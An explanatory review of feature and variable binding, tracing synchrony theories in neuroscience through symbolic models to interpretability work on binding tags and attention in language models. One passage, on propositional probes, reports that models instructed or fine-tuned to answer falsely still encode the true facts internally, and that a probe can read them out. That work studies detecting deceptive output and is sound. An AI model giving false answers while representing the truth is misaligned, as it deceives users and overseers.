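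Roelfsema concludes that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that represent the attended object. In the curve task, neurons responding to the target curve fired more, and the increase spread along the curve from its start. There is also some causal evidence. When Kirchberger and colleagues silenced the visual cortex of mice just after its initial response, the mice could still see a striped pattern on a plain background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. Silencing removes both the rate and the timing of spikes, so the experiment shows that later activity matters, but not which aspect of it matters.

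Raised firing rates can mark only one group at a time, because a second group with raised rates would merge with the first. Roelfsema accepts this and cites an experiment in which people who had to trace several curves traced them one by one. Rosenblatt's feedback remedy had the same limit.

Some researchers still defend binding by timing. Karimian and colleagues had eight people look for a rectangle in a texture of small striped rings, for 750 trials a day. The rings in the rectangle had more uniform contrasts than the rest. People did worse as the contrasts varied more and as the rings were spaced further apart, and synchrony in the oscillator model followed the same pattern. The model's connection strengths came from recordings in monkeys, which makes the match more impressive. People improved over eight sessions, and so did the model when connections between synchronised groups grew stronger.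 When the rectangle moved to another part of the screen, people's performance fell back to about the level of the second session, which fits a change in local connections.

They recorded no brain activity, however. Synchrony in the model predicted people's answers better than the difference in firing rate between figure and background, but only by about 1.4 standard errors. Those rates came from the same model, which has no attention or feedback, so the comparison doesn't test Roelfsema's account. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper wrote that the match with behaviour "is not a demonstration of mechanism". Karimian and colleagues agree that they haven't shown a direct link between gamma synchrony and perception, and now claim only that synchrony remains a viable explanation.

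*Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks* (Singer and Effenberger, 2025) compares simulated recurrent networks whose units can oscillate with ones whose units only accumulate input. The oscillating networks were substantially better at recognising patterns. This is a reason to think that oscillations are useful for computation, but a network can benefit from oscillating without using a separate phase for each object.

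*Binding of cortical functional modules by synchronous high-frequency oscillations* (Garrett, Verzhbinsky and colleagues, 2024) examined faster rhythms in recordings from people. It found that bursts at about 90 Hz occurred together in distant parts of the cortex more often during reading. *Global coincident bursts of high frequency oscillations across the human cortex* (2026) reports that several groups have found fast oscillations in different areas within 500 ms of each other, and calls their exact role in perceptual binding debatable. Bursts that coincide this loosely may help areas work together, but they can't show which colour goes with which shape, because 500 ms spans 20 gamma cycles at 40 Hz.

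The evidence from vision is mostly against the idea that synchrony marks features as belonging to the same object. The strongest evidence comes from the curve experiments, which measured grouping and synchrony in the same animals at the same time. These experiments are less informative about language and reasoning. A viewer can take in objects one after another, but a network needs at least two bindings at once to represent that cats chase dogs.

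### One inference in three phases

Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde extended binding by timing to variables in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993). Their system, SHRUTI, has a unit for each role of each relation. It binds a role to a filler by firing the role's unit in time with the filler's unit.

Suppose SHRUTI is given the fact that John gave Mary a book. The units for John, Mary and the book each fire at a different moment in the cycle, and the units for giver, recipient and gift fire in time with them, respectively. The system has two rules: whoever receives something owns it, and whoever owns something can sell it. Each rule is a set of fixed connections between role units. The first rule connects recipient to owner and gift to thing owned. Because a unit fires in time with its input, the owner unit begins to fire in time with Mary's.

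| Moment in the cycle | The fact | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | John, giver | John, giver | John, giver |
| Second | Mary, recipient | Mary, recipient, owner | Mary, recipient, owner, seller |
| Third | book, gift | book, gift, thing owned | book, gift, thing owned, thing for sale |

SHRUTI has now inferred that Mary can sell the book. It needed no unit for "Mary as owner", and the same connections would work for anyone else who received anything. This is full variable binding, because the rule applies whatever the variable's value is. A chain of ten rules takes ten steps however many other rules the system contains, because activity spreads along all of them in parallel.

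Three phases hold seven bindings here, because everything that is true of Mary shares her phase. The limit is therefore on the number of individuals, not bindings. A 25 ms cycle has room for five individuals if spikes within 5 ms count as simultaneous, and for two if the window is 10 ms. Shadlen and Movshon used these figures to argue that timing adds little to what neurons can represent. Shastri and Ajjanagadde allowed for about ten individuals. A slower rhythm would fit more, but each unit would fire less often and the system would reason more slowly.

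Separate phases aren't enough when the same relation appears twice. In "cats chase dogs while owls chase mice", the four animals have four phases, and "chaser" fires with both the cats and the owls. Nothing then shows whether the cats are chasing the dogs or the mice. SHRUTI keeps about three copies of each relation, so that each clause can use separate units when timing can't distinguish them.

LISA, a model of analogy that John Hummel and Keith Holyoak described in *Distributed Representations of Structure* (1997), gives a phase to each role-filler pair instead of to each individual, as SHRUTI does. For "cats chase dogs", the units for cats and chaser fire together, then those for dogs and chased. In "John loves John", John has one phase in SHRUTI but two in LISA, one for each role.

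Each of LISA's units also activates units for its semantic features, which is how the model finds analogies. When "chaser" fires, its features partly activate "hunter" in a stored sentence such as "owls hunt mice", and "hunter" in turn activates "owls". Because "cats" is firing at the same time, LISA learns to match cats with owls, although the animals' own features would not favour that match over cats with mice.

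LISA can keep four to six role-filler pairs apart at once, which is two or three statements with two roles each. Hummel and Holyoak regarded this limit as a strength, since people also struggle to keep many relations in mind at once. Timing can't account for long-term memory, though, because a binding in phase disappears when the firing stops. LISA therefore stores a fact such as "cats chase dogs" in dedicated units that record which filler goes with which role, and SHRUTI also stores its long-term facts in fixed connections.

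### Artificial neurons with a phase

Engineers have built phase into artificial networks by replacing each unit's activity with a complex number, which can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length shows how strongly a feature is present, and its angle shows which object the feature belongs to. The network doesn't need actual spikes or cycles.

Sindy Löwe and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, building on earlier work by Reichert and Serre. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct images. Only the lengths of the output arrows had to match the image, which left the angles free, and the network learned to give different objects different angles without labels for the objects.

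A unit in this network combines two inputs of strengths a and b in the following way. It adds the arrows, measures the length of the result, and averages that length with a + b. If the inputs have the same phase, the output is a + b. If they have opposite phases, it is

½(|a − b| + a + b),

which equals whichever of a and b is larger. For inputs of 3 and 2, the output is 5 when they belong together and 3 when they don't, so the unit ignores the weaker input. Its own phase is that of the summed arrow. This answers one of Shadlen and Movshon's worries about reading out synchrony, that the neurons which read the signal would no longer carry the tag themselves. In an artificial network they can pass it on, though this doesn't show that neurons in the cortex could.

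The complex-valued autoencoder worked only on simple greyscale images with up to three objects. One reason is that the arrows for different objects must share a circle, so adding objects brings them closer together. Two arrows can be 180 degrees apart, but ten can be only 36 degrees apart on average. In *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), Löwe and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional arrows with arrows in more dimensions. In ten dimensions, the arrows for ten objects can all be at right angles to one another. With this change and features from a pretrained vision network as input, the method could separate objects in real photographs.

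Miyato and colleagues returned to oscillators in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Their units are also arrows in several dimensions, all of length 1. Over a number of steps, each unit turns under the influence of the others, following a generalised Kuramoto equation. Units for the same object tend to end up pointing the same way. The network's learned features matched objects better than those of a similar network without oscillators and those of well-known models trained without labels. The units did particularly well at finding objects when the researchers built them into attention layers.

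Muzellec (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, investigated where the benefit comes from by testing networks on overlapping handwritten digits and noisy images. Networks with Kuramoto synchronisation beat ordinary networks, but they had two numbers per unit instead of one. They also beat complex-valued networks that did not synchronise, which is a more telling comparison because both have two numbers per unit.

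*From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) describes a network of spiking units that comes closer to von der Malsburg's original picture. When the network was shown two squares, the units for each square came to fire together, and the two groups fired in opposite phases. But one square was twice as bright as the other, and the network relied on this difference to separate the groups. A simple brightness threshold could also have separated the squares. A harder test would use two identical squares, or a square and a circle in each of two colours.

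In these networks, a phase can be enough to keep several objects apart, and adding one often helps, but that doesn't mean a network needs one.

### What synchrony predicts for a transformer

The strong prediction is that a network without a timing signal can't hold several bindings at once. It assumes that the only way to avoid von der Malsburg's superposition catastrophe, other than timing, is to have a unit for every combination.

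Researchers can test binding by timing with a standard transformer because it has no oscillations. It computes each layer once for each token, using ordinary numbers. Singer and Effenberger point out that designers leave out temporal dynamics so that training can run in parallel. A model does produce its answer over time, one token after another, but an experimenter can give it a whole text and look only at the first token of the answer.

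Many transformers mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. The angle of rotation is a little like a phase, but it depends on where the token is rather than what it belongs with, so "red" and "square" get different angles in "red square" even though they describe the same object. Models such as GPT-2 add position vectors instead and have no such rotation. Because transformers have a separate vector for each token, they can also use space to keep bindings apart, where von der Malsburg used time. The strictest test is therefore one in which a single vector has to hold several bindings.

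The strong prediction has already failed that test on paper. The tensor product for "cats chase dogs" held two bindings in four fixed numbers, and McCoy and colleagues' restricted transformer held a whole list in one vector. A defender of timing could say that the brain can't use such codes, but that would be a claim about neurons, not networks in general. If large language models also keep several bindings apart, this confirms that timing is unnecessary in a trained network of realistic size. If they don't, this proves little, because poor training could explain the failure.

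The prediction from synchrony can be stated without reference to timing. A network shows that two items belong together by giving both the same mark, the mark doesn't depend on what the items are, and only a limited number of marks is available. The mark would be a phase in the brain and could be a vector added to the residual stream in a transformer. Researchers have found content-independent marks in language models.

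This prediction differs from a plain role-filler code because it requires a shared mark. A role-filler code for "cats chase dogs" combines the cats with the role "agent", but it doesn't need a third element that appears on both. If a shared mark binds features, an experimenter could give "red" the mark that "circle" has, and the model should then answer that the circle is red. The same should hold for any other colour and shape.

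Transformers provide only a loose test of binding by synchrony, because other mechanisms can also mark which features belong together. A computer program that labels its records 1, 2 and 3 uses such marks and would pass the same test. A limit on the number of marks is even weaker evidence for synchrony. In the brain, the limit would follow from the length of the oscillation cycle and the precision of spike timing, but a vector with thousands of entries has room for far more than five or ten distinct marks. If a language model began to fail at five or ten pairs, the cause might be that its training texts rarely contained more.

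Errors would better show whether a network binds by phase or by order. If five pairs are assigned evenly spaced phases in a cycle, the fifth phase is as close to the first as the second is. When noise blurs the phases, the network should therefore confuse the first pair with the last as often as with the second. If the network instead marks each pair's place in the order, confusing the first pair with the last should be its rarest error.

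## Shared tags on entities and attributes in language models

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found tags in language models that do much the same job as phases do in binding by timing. They gave models texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same statement about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to combine the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it learned in training, with the pairing of Bob and Thailand. That pairing comes only from the text, so the model's activations must represent it.

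Feng and Steinhardt call the names entities and the countries attributes. They hypothesize that the model gives each pair a binding ID, a tag on both members. Alice and France get the tag for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get the tag for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with the same tag. The tags don't depend on the words, so any other first pair would get the same tag as Alice and France.

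### Replacing and moving activations

If the activations at "France" contain only the country and its tag, an experimenter should be able to replace them with those of the first country in another text. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters on a second text about different people. They copied the activations of that text's first country, at every layer, over those of France, leaving all other activations unchanged. If the new country is Italy, the model should now place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok, and the results followed this pattern. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model matched the new name to the new country, and it gave all the answers roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

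Italy and Alice never appeared in the same text. They shared only the fact that each belonged to the first pair in its text, so the model must have used something like that to connect them. It could have been position, however, because Italy's activations were exactly where France's had been.

A second experiment tested this. Because this model marks position by rotation, an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If position determined the pairing, the answers should have reversed. Moving the names made almost no difference, while moving the countries gradually made the later country slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this effect as a bias rather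 than part of binding. That seems right, because a general preference for the later country doesn't distinguish Alice's country from Bob's.

### Swapping the tags alone

Feng and Steinhardt next proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the word. The vector for an entity e in pair number k would then be

f(e) + b(k),

where f(e) depends only on the word and b(k) only on the pair. Attributes follow the same form with their own f and b, so strictly speaking a binding ID consists of two vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute.

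If this is right, the tags can be changed without changing the words. Averaging over many texts cancels out the words, so the average difference between second and first entities is b(2) − b(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first name and subtracted it from the second. They did the same for the countries. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text, after correcting for its general preference for some answers.

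| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy almost to zero, which means that the model nearly always gave the other person's city. If the swap had merely damaged the representation, accuracy should have fallen only to about 0.5, the level of a guess between two cities. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, as expected.

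The model could also reason from the altered pairs. In a harder version of the task, the model was given additional facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and had to name one person's favourite colour. With a 65-billion-parameter model, swapping one set of tags cut agreement with the original text from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28. Swapping both sets brought it back to 0.71–0.77.

### A continuous space of tags

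Feng and Steinhardt found that some binding IDs are closer to each other than others, unlike the labels 1, 2 and 3 that a computer program might give its pairs. They first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy to chance. Then they moved the tags apart again, using combinations of the tag differences they had measured in texts with three pairs.

The model's accuracy recovered whenever the two new tags were far enough apart, even if they were well outside the region between the original three. It stayed near 50 per cent when the new tags were close together. The tags therefore seem to lie in a continuous space in which distance determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart.

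Edits of this kind worked on most of the tasks Feng and Steinhardt tried, in both the LLaMA and Pythia model families, and worked better in larger models. To find out whether different tasks use the same tags, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in the capitals task, this time with three people, and replaced them with tags estimated from other tasks. Chance accuracy was 0.33.

| Source of the tags | Example | Accuracy on capitals |
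|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is red | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a sentence about the person's work | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | None | 0.31 |

The 0.88 is a ceiling, because those tags came from the capitals task itself. Tags from the parallel lists did almost as well, even though those lists put all the names before all the countries, so a tag can't just mark which sentence a word is in. Tags from biographies did much worse, possibly because a biography covers many tokens and the method estimates a tag at a single position.

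Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism in one task, where they gave an instruction-tuned model two lettered options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They copied in activations from a text with the letters exchanged, but only those at the end of each option, where the tokens were the same in both texts. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. If the model had used binding IDs, nothing should have changed, because the copied activations would have contained the same word and the same tag. The activations at the end of "Negative" must already have contained the letter that went with it, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. It isn't clear why the model did this here and not in the capitals task, since a model could equally well copy "Alice" forward to "France".

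### Why addition is enough

Tags don't show which name goes with which country if everything is still summed into one vector. Let s be the tag for the first pair and t the tag for the second, where we ignore the difference between name tags and country tags. The table compares the original text with a version in which the countries are swapped.

| Text | First name | First country | Second name | Second country | Sum of all four |
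|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice + s | France + s | Bob + t | Thailand + t | Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + 2s + 2t |
| Countries exchanged | Alice + s | Thailand + s | Bob + t | France + t | Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + 2s + 2t |

The sums are identical because adding vectors doesn't record which tag belongs to which word. This is why Smolensky and Plate multiplied vectors to bind them. But a transformer keeps the four vectors at separate token positions, where the two texts do differ, because Thailand has tag t in the first text and tag s in the second.

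An attention head can use this difference. Suppose the last position has already obtained Bob's tag, t, and uses it as its query. Suppose also that the word and tag vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and that the head multiplies its dot products by 4. In the original text, "France + s" then scores 0 and "Thailand + t" scores 4, so the softmax gives them weights of about 0.02 and 0.98. If the head's values keep the words and drop the tags, its output is about 0.02 France + 0.98 Thailand.

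The head has now done the multiplication that the stored vectors lacked, since it multiplies each country by how well that country's tag matches the query. Without the softmax and the scaling, its output for a query q would be

France × (s · q) + Thailand × (t · q).

Unbinding the tensor product France ⊗ s + Thailand ⊗ t with q gives exactly the same result. The model can therefore store sums and compute the product only at retrieval, as long as each country has its own vector.

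This explanation predicts trouble when one token has to hold two pairings. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences that seem to require this: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to be paired with Alice as preparer and with Bob as consumer. If the model just adds Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes to the vector for "food", it adds the same four to the vector for "drinks", and the pairings are lost.

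Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the test, scored barely above chance when it had to complete statements such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the names come later and can each hold one pairing. Since the grammar is simple in all three versions, the shared token is the most likely cause of the errors.

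Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest models tested, mostly got the hard sentences right. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how. These models might have a direction for a combination such as "Alice prepares", which would be something like a product inside a single vector. Or they might store one pairing at "food" and the other at the full stop, which would be another way of keeping the pairings at separate tokens.

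A vector can also contain information about a second entity that the model doesn't use for binding. In descriptions of several characters, Bogdan and Lindsey could read Alice's trait from the tokens about Bob, who came next. Qwen3-32B used this copy of the trait to work out who came after Alice. But when the model had to name the tall character, changing the copy had no effect, while changing Alice's own tokens did. For this kind of question, the model apparently relied on the tokens where the text stated the pairing.

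### Tags as ordinal numbers

Alice and France are also the first name and the first country mentioned, so their tag might only mean "first". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this kind of tag, an ordering ID. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for example with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations for the box's letter in this last phrase. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the boxes lined up in order of mention along a single direction.

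Pushing the first box's representation along this direction changed the model's answer from coffee to stone, then to the map in the third box, and so on. Equal pushes did not always move the answer forward by exactly one box. In one example, six equal pushes gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and skipping the coat in the fourth box. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a push of the same size can stay within one range or jump over the next.

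Order of mention is different from token position. Adding a phrase such as "I will find out that" to the start of the text moves every box to a later position but doesn't change the order of the boxes. When Dai and colleagues varied the length of such phrases, the value along the direction correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with phrase length.

Their most important control removed the binding by rewriting the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order of the objects along this direction still matched the order of the boxes almost as closely as before. The model apparently numbers things whether or not they belong together. In the capitals task, the tags on Alice and France could therefore be two separate counts that happen to be equal.

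Separate counts would fail if Box Z held three objects, because the fourth object would then be in the second box. Dai and colleagues tried texts of this kind and found that objects still tended to be closer to their own box along the direction than to other boxes, which is more than a plain count of objects would achieve. But they measured only at the question at the end, when the model may already have looked up the object's box. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also examined activations at the question and concluded that they encode a count of facts, not entities. The two studies agree that order matters but not fully on what the model is counting.

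A single number is not enough to identify an attribute when each person has several. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, the activations for the cities formed a grid, with one direction for the person and the other for the relation, such as birthplace or home. Adding two tags to each city would produce this arrangement. When the researchers shifted only the relation in the activations, the model became more likely to name the same person's city for the next relation.

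The relation's number also reflects more than order. Changing the order of the facts about later people left the grid largely intact, so the numbering seems to follow the order in which the text first introduces the relations. But relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", were also close together, so the tags seem to contain some of the meaning that a role such as "birthplace" would have. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise found both lexical and positional signals in the tokens for entities.

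### Reading whole statements from activations

If tags mark which attributes belong to which entities, a researcher should be able to use them to read statements directly from a model's activations. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a probe that does this in three steps.

1. Linear probes find the tokens that represent a name, a country, an occupation or a food.
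2. For each country, occupation or food, the method measures how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. It pairs the item with the best-matching name and outputs a statement, such as that Alice lives in Laos.

The second step requires separating the tags from everything else in the vector. Feng and colleagues moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which country went with which name. They considered a small change x to the names and a small change y to the countries. Let F(x, y) be the probability of a correct answer, which starts at 0.5. F rises if x and y make the tags match again, so the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to x and y shows which directions matter for binding. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 most important of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

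The match between two tokens is a weighted inner product of their vectors in these 50 dimensions. The method uses the same dimensions for names and attributes, so it would hardly work if their tags were unrelated. Its success is evidence that a name and its attribute have similar tags, which the swap experiments alone could not show.

Feng and colleagues applied the probe to Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Each text contained six facts, three about each of two people. They developed the method on simple template sentences and tested it on versions that another model had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. For comparison, they asked Tulu 2 about the facts directly. Overlap in the table is the number of statements on both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number on either list.

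| Text | All six right, probe (per cent) | All six right, model's answers (per cent) | Overlap, probe | Overlap, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55 | 93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If a method found all six items but assigned half of them to the wrong person, its list and the true list would share three of the nine distinct statements between them, an overlap of 0.33. The probe got the same score on the templates when Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones. The score of 0.90 on stories therefore reflects a good deal of correct binding. Some of the errors in Spanish are not binding errors, since the probe for foods found exactly the right foods in only 58 per cent of the texts.

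The probe was often right when the model's answers were wrong. When the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model got all six facts right at most 7 per cent of the time, while the probe did about as well as before. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give false answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth. The probe's overlap was still 0.68, though the probe got all six facts right only 9 per cent of the time. In these cases, the model must have bound most of the facts correctly and gone wrong later.

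With three people, the probe could not reliably separate the second from the third, although swapping activations in the same 50 dimensions did exchange their attributes. The probe was also somewhat more accurate when a person's gender fitted the stereotype for their occupation, so the stereotype may affect the binding itself and not just the answer. The later grid-based method did better on this test, with an accuracy of 0.95 for stereotypical pairs and 0.94 for the others.

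### Whether theory predicted the tags

The swap experiment confirms that a large trained network can keep bindings distinct without timing. Swapping the tags also swapped which attribute was paired with which entity, as the synchrony account predicts once timing is left out. This is only modest evidence for that version of the account, because any system of shared tags would have produced the same result.

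The geometry also fits numbers better than phases. The seven boxes lined up in order along one direction, which seven phases spread evenly around a cycle could not do, because a circle seen from the side goes up and then comes back down. Phases could line up if the marks occupied only part of the cycle, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

Role-filler theory can describe the tags by treating "first pair" as a role and Alice and France as its fillers. The general formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted also allows fillers and roles to be combined by addition. If each filler vector f and each role vector r has an extra entry of 1, their product contains f and r as separate parts, which the matrix W can add. The formula would therefore have fitted whether the model added or multiplied the vectors.

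In a pure product code, moving a word from agent to patient changes the matrix by an amount that depends on the word, so one average change shouldn't work for every word. With the earlier vectors, moving the cats changes the matrix by [−1 1; −2 2], while moving the dogs changes it by [−3 3; −1 1]. Feng and Steinhardt used one average change for all names and it worked almost perfectly, which favours addition. This isn't conclusive, because all names may share a large part of their vectors, and an average change would move that part correctly even in a product code. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) adds that such averages can miss binding information that a model represents nonlinearly. The experiments show that changing an additive tag is enough to change the answer, but the vector may also contain other binding information.

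Neither theory explains when a network will learn to use tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens with the same structure as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". Swapping tags reversed the answer in nearly every case when the vocabulary was large, but in only 23 per cent of cases when it had five tokens. When each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the figure was 44 per cent.

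The old argument against having one unit for every combination explains the first of these results quite well. Five tokens allow at most 800 sequences, so a network can learn them one by one. With thousands of tokens, there are too many sequences to learn this way, and a general method works better.

Li and Webb also trained a network without attention, and swapping tags reversed its answers every time. This result is compatible with the explanation based on separate token vectors, because the network received its tokens side by side in one long vector, where each had its own place. Li and Webb leave open how the network did the binding. Role-filler theory's firmest prediction is that additive tags can't work in a network without such places. The prediction held in McCoy and colleagues' restricted transformer, which had only one vector for a whole list.

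## How attention retrieves a bound item

A tag on a name and a country is useful only if a later step can match the two. To answer a question about Bob, a model has to use Bob's tag to find Thailand, and attention is the only part of a transformer that can fetch information from another token. In the example with two countries, an attention head without its softmax gave the same output as unbinding a tensor product. This holds for any number of items and any vectors.

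### Attention without the softmax

At each position it can attend to, a head has a key k and a value v. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give two ways to write its output for a query q when the softmax is missing:

v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q.

On the left side, the head compares the query with each key and multiplies each value by the result. On the right side, it takes the outer product of each value with its key, adds these products into one matrix, and multiplies the matrix by the query. The two sides are equal because each row of v ⊗ k is the key multiplied by one entry of v, so (v ⊗ k)q = v(k · q). The right side is Smolensky's method of unbinding, with values as fillers, keys as roles and the query as the role to look up.

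For example, let the values be cat (1, 2) and dog (3, 1), and let their keys be the overlapping roles from before, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) matches the first key with a score of 1 and the second with 0.6, so the output is

(1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (2.8, 2.6).

The tensor product gave this same mixture of cat and dog, crosstalk included.

Schmidhuber described networks of the right-hand form in the early 1990s. In these "fast weight programmers", one network writes outer products into the weights of another as it reads its input. Schlag and colleagues point out that fast weight programmers and transformers learn their own keys and values, whereas in Smolensky's scheme the theorist knows the structure in advance and assigns the roles.

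The two sides of the equation give identical outputs, including any crosstalk, but need different amounts of memory. The left-hand side keeps every key and value, so its storage grows with the text, while the right-hand side needs only one matrix of fixed size. The extra storage does not improve the outputs here, though *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) acknowledges that the difference in memory may make the equivalence look puzzling.

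### What the softmax changes

The softmax replaces each score k · q with its exponential and divides by the total, so only the differences between scores matter. In the example, scores of 1 and 0.6 become weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, which is no improvement. If the query is ten times longer, however, the scores are 10 and 6, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is (1.04, 1.98), which is nearly cat. Without the softmax, the longer query would only multiply the whole mixture by ten. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) describes this sharpening as crucial for precise retrieval.

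The softmax also makes it possible to distinguish three roles using keys with only two entries, which the earlier role vectors could not do. For example, the keys (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are evenly spaced around a circle. A query of (10, 0) gives scores of 10, −5 and −5, and the softmax then gives the second and third items less than a millionth of the weight combined.

Mathematically, this is still unbinding, but from a much larger tensor product. The exponential of a score is

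1 + (k · q) + (k · q)²/2 + (k · q)³/6 + …

and (k · q)² is the inner product of k ⊗ k with q ⊗ q. The head therefore behaves as if each key were a longer vector that also contained all the products of its own entries, and then divides by the total. These longer keys have infinitely many entries, so no finite matrix can store the bindings exactly for every possible query, and the model has to keep its keys and values separately. Linear transformers, the models that Schlag and colleagues set out to improve, use a simpler comparison with finite keys. They need much less memory, but the crosstalk returns.

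Softmax attention also has a disadvantage. Its weights add up to 1, so when no key matches the query, a softmax head still outputs an average of the available values, while a linear head outputs nearly nothing.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, suggests that attention unbinds well when keys are nearly at right angles to one another and the weights are concentrated on few positions, and that variables get confused when these conditions fail. This argument is conceptual and needs to be tested with measurements of real keys. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, found that the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in the smallest GPT-2 are nearly orthogonal, which means they roughly preserve the angles between vectors. Such a matrix can keep two roles apart if the residual stream already separates them,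 but this finding doesn't establish whether the residual stream does so.

The equation holds for every attention head, including one with random weights, so it is not evidence of binding in trained models. A head binds roles to fillers only if its keys represent roles or something that serves the same function.

### A transformer built to bind

Researchers can ensure that the keys represent roles by choosing them by hand. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) wrote a symbolic program and a compiler that turns it into the weights of a transformer. The network completes a pattern after one example. Shown that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", it has to turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)".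 The patterns can consist of random symbols, so the network can't rely on knowing English.

The program is a list of condition-action rules, each of which becomes one layer. The vector at each token has a separate block of entries for every variable, such as the symbol, its position and the part of the pattern it belongs to. Within a block, the entry for the current value is 1 and the rest are 0. This is the simplest form of tensor product representation, with variables as roles and their values as fillers.

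Suppose a rule retrieves the first symbol of the second phrase. Its query has a 1 for "first symbol" and a 1 for "second phrase". The inner product with a token's key counts the matches, so a token that meets both requirements scores 2 and a token that meets only one scores 1. The layer divides each score by the number of requirements and copies the chosen value from the first token whose result is exactly 1. If no token qualifies, the layer leaves the vector unchanged, which an ordinary softmax can't do.

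This all-or-nothing selection is one of several differences from a standard transformer. The network also has no processing within a position apart from attention, and it resets every block to a clean value after each layer. Smolensky and colleagues proved that, with these changes and with layers that can repeat, their rule language can express any computation a computer can perform.

Matching queries to keys is therefore enough for variable binding in a network close to a transformer. This is a good answer to the claim that such a network could not manipulate symbols at all. Smolensky and colleagues say they have not addressed whether training leads to anything similar. They offer their design as a source of hypotheses about trained models, which only experiments on those models can test.

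### Pointers and indirection

A computer program often stores the address of a value instead of the value itself. Programmers call the address a pointer and use the term "indirection" for reaching a value through its address. Cognitive scientists have proposed that brains do something similar.

In 2013 Trenton Kriete and colleagues built a model of the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions). In the model, one group of neurons holds a word, and another group, which represents a role such as the agent, holds a pointer to the first group's location. When the model has to name the agent, the pointer determines which group may send its contents onward. Because the pointer doesn't depend on the word, the model can handle words in roles they never had in training.

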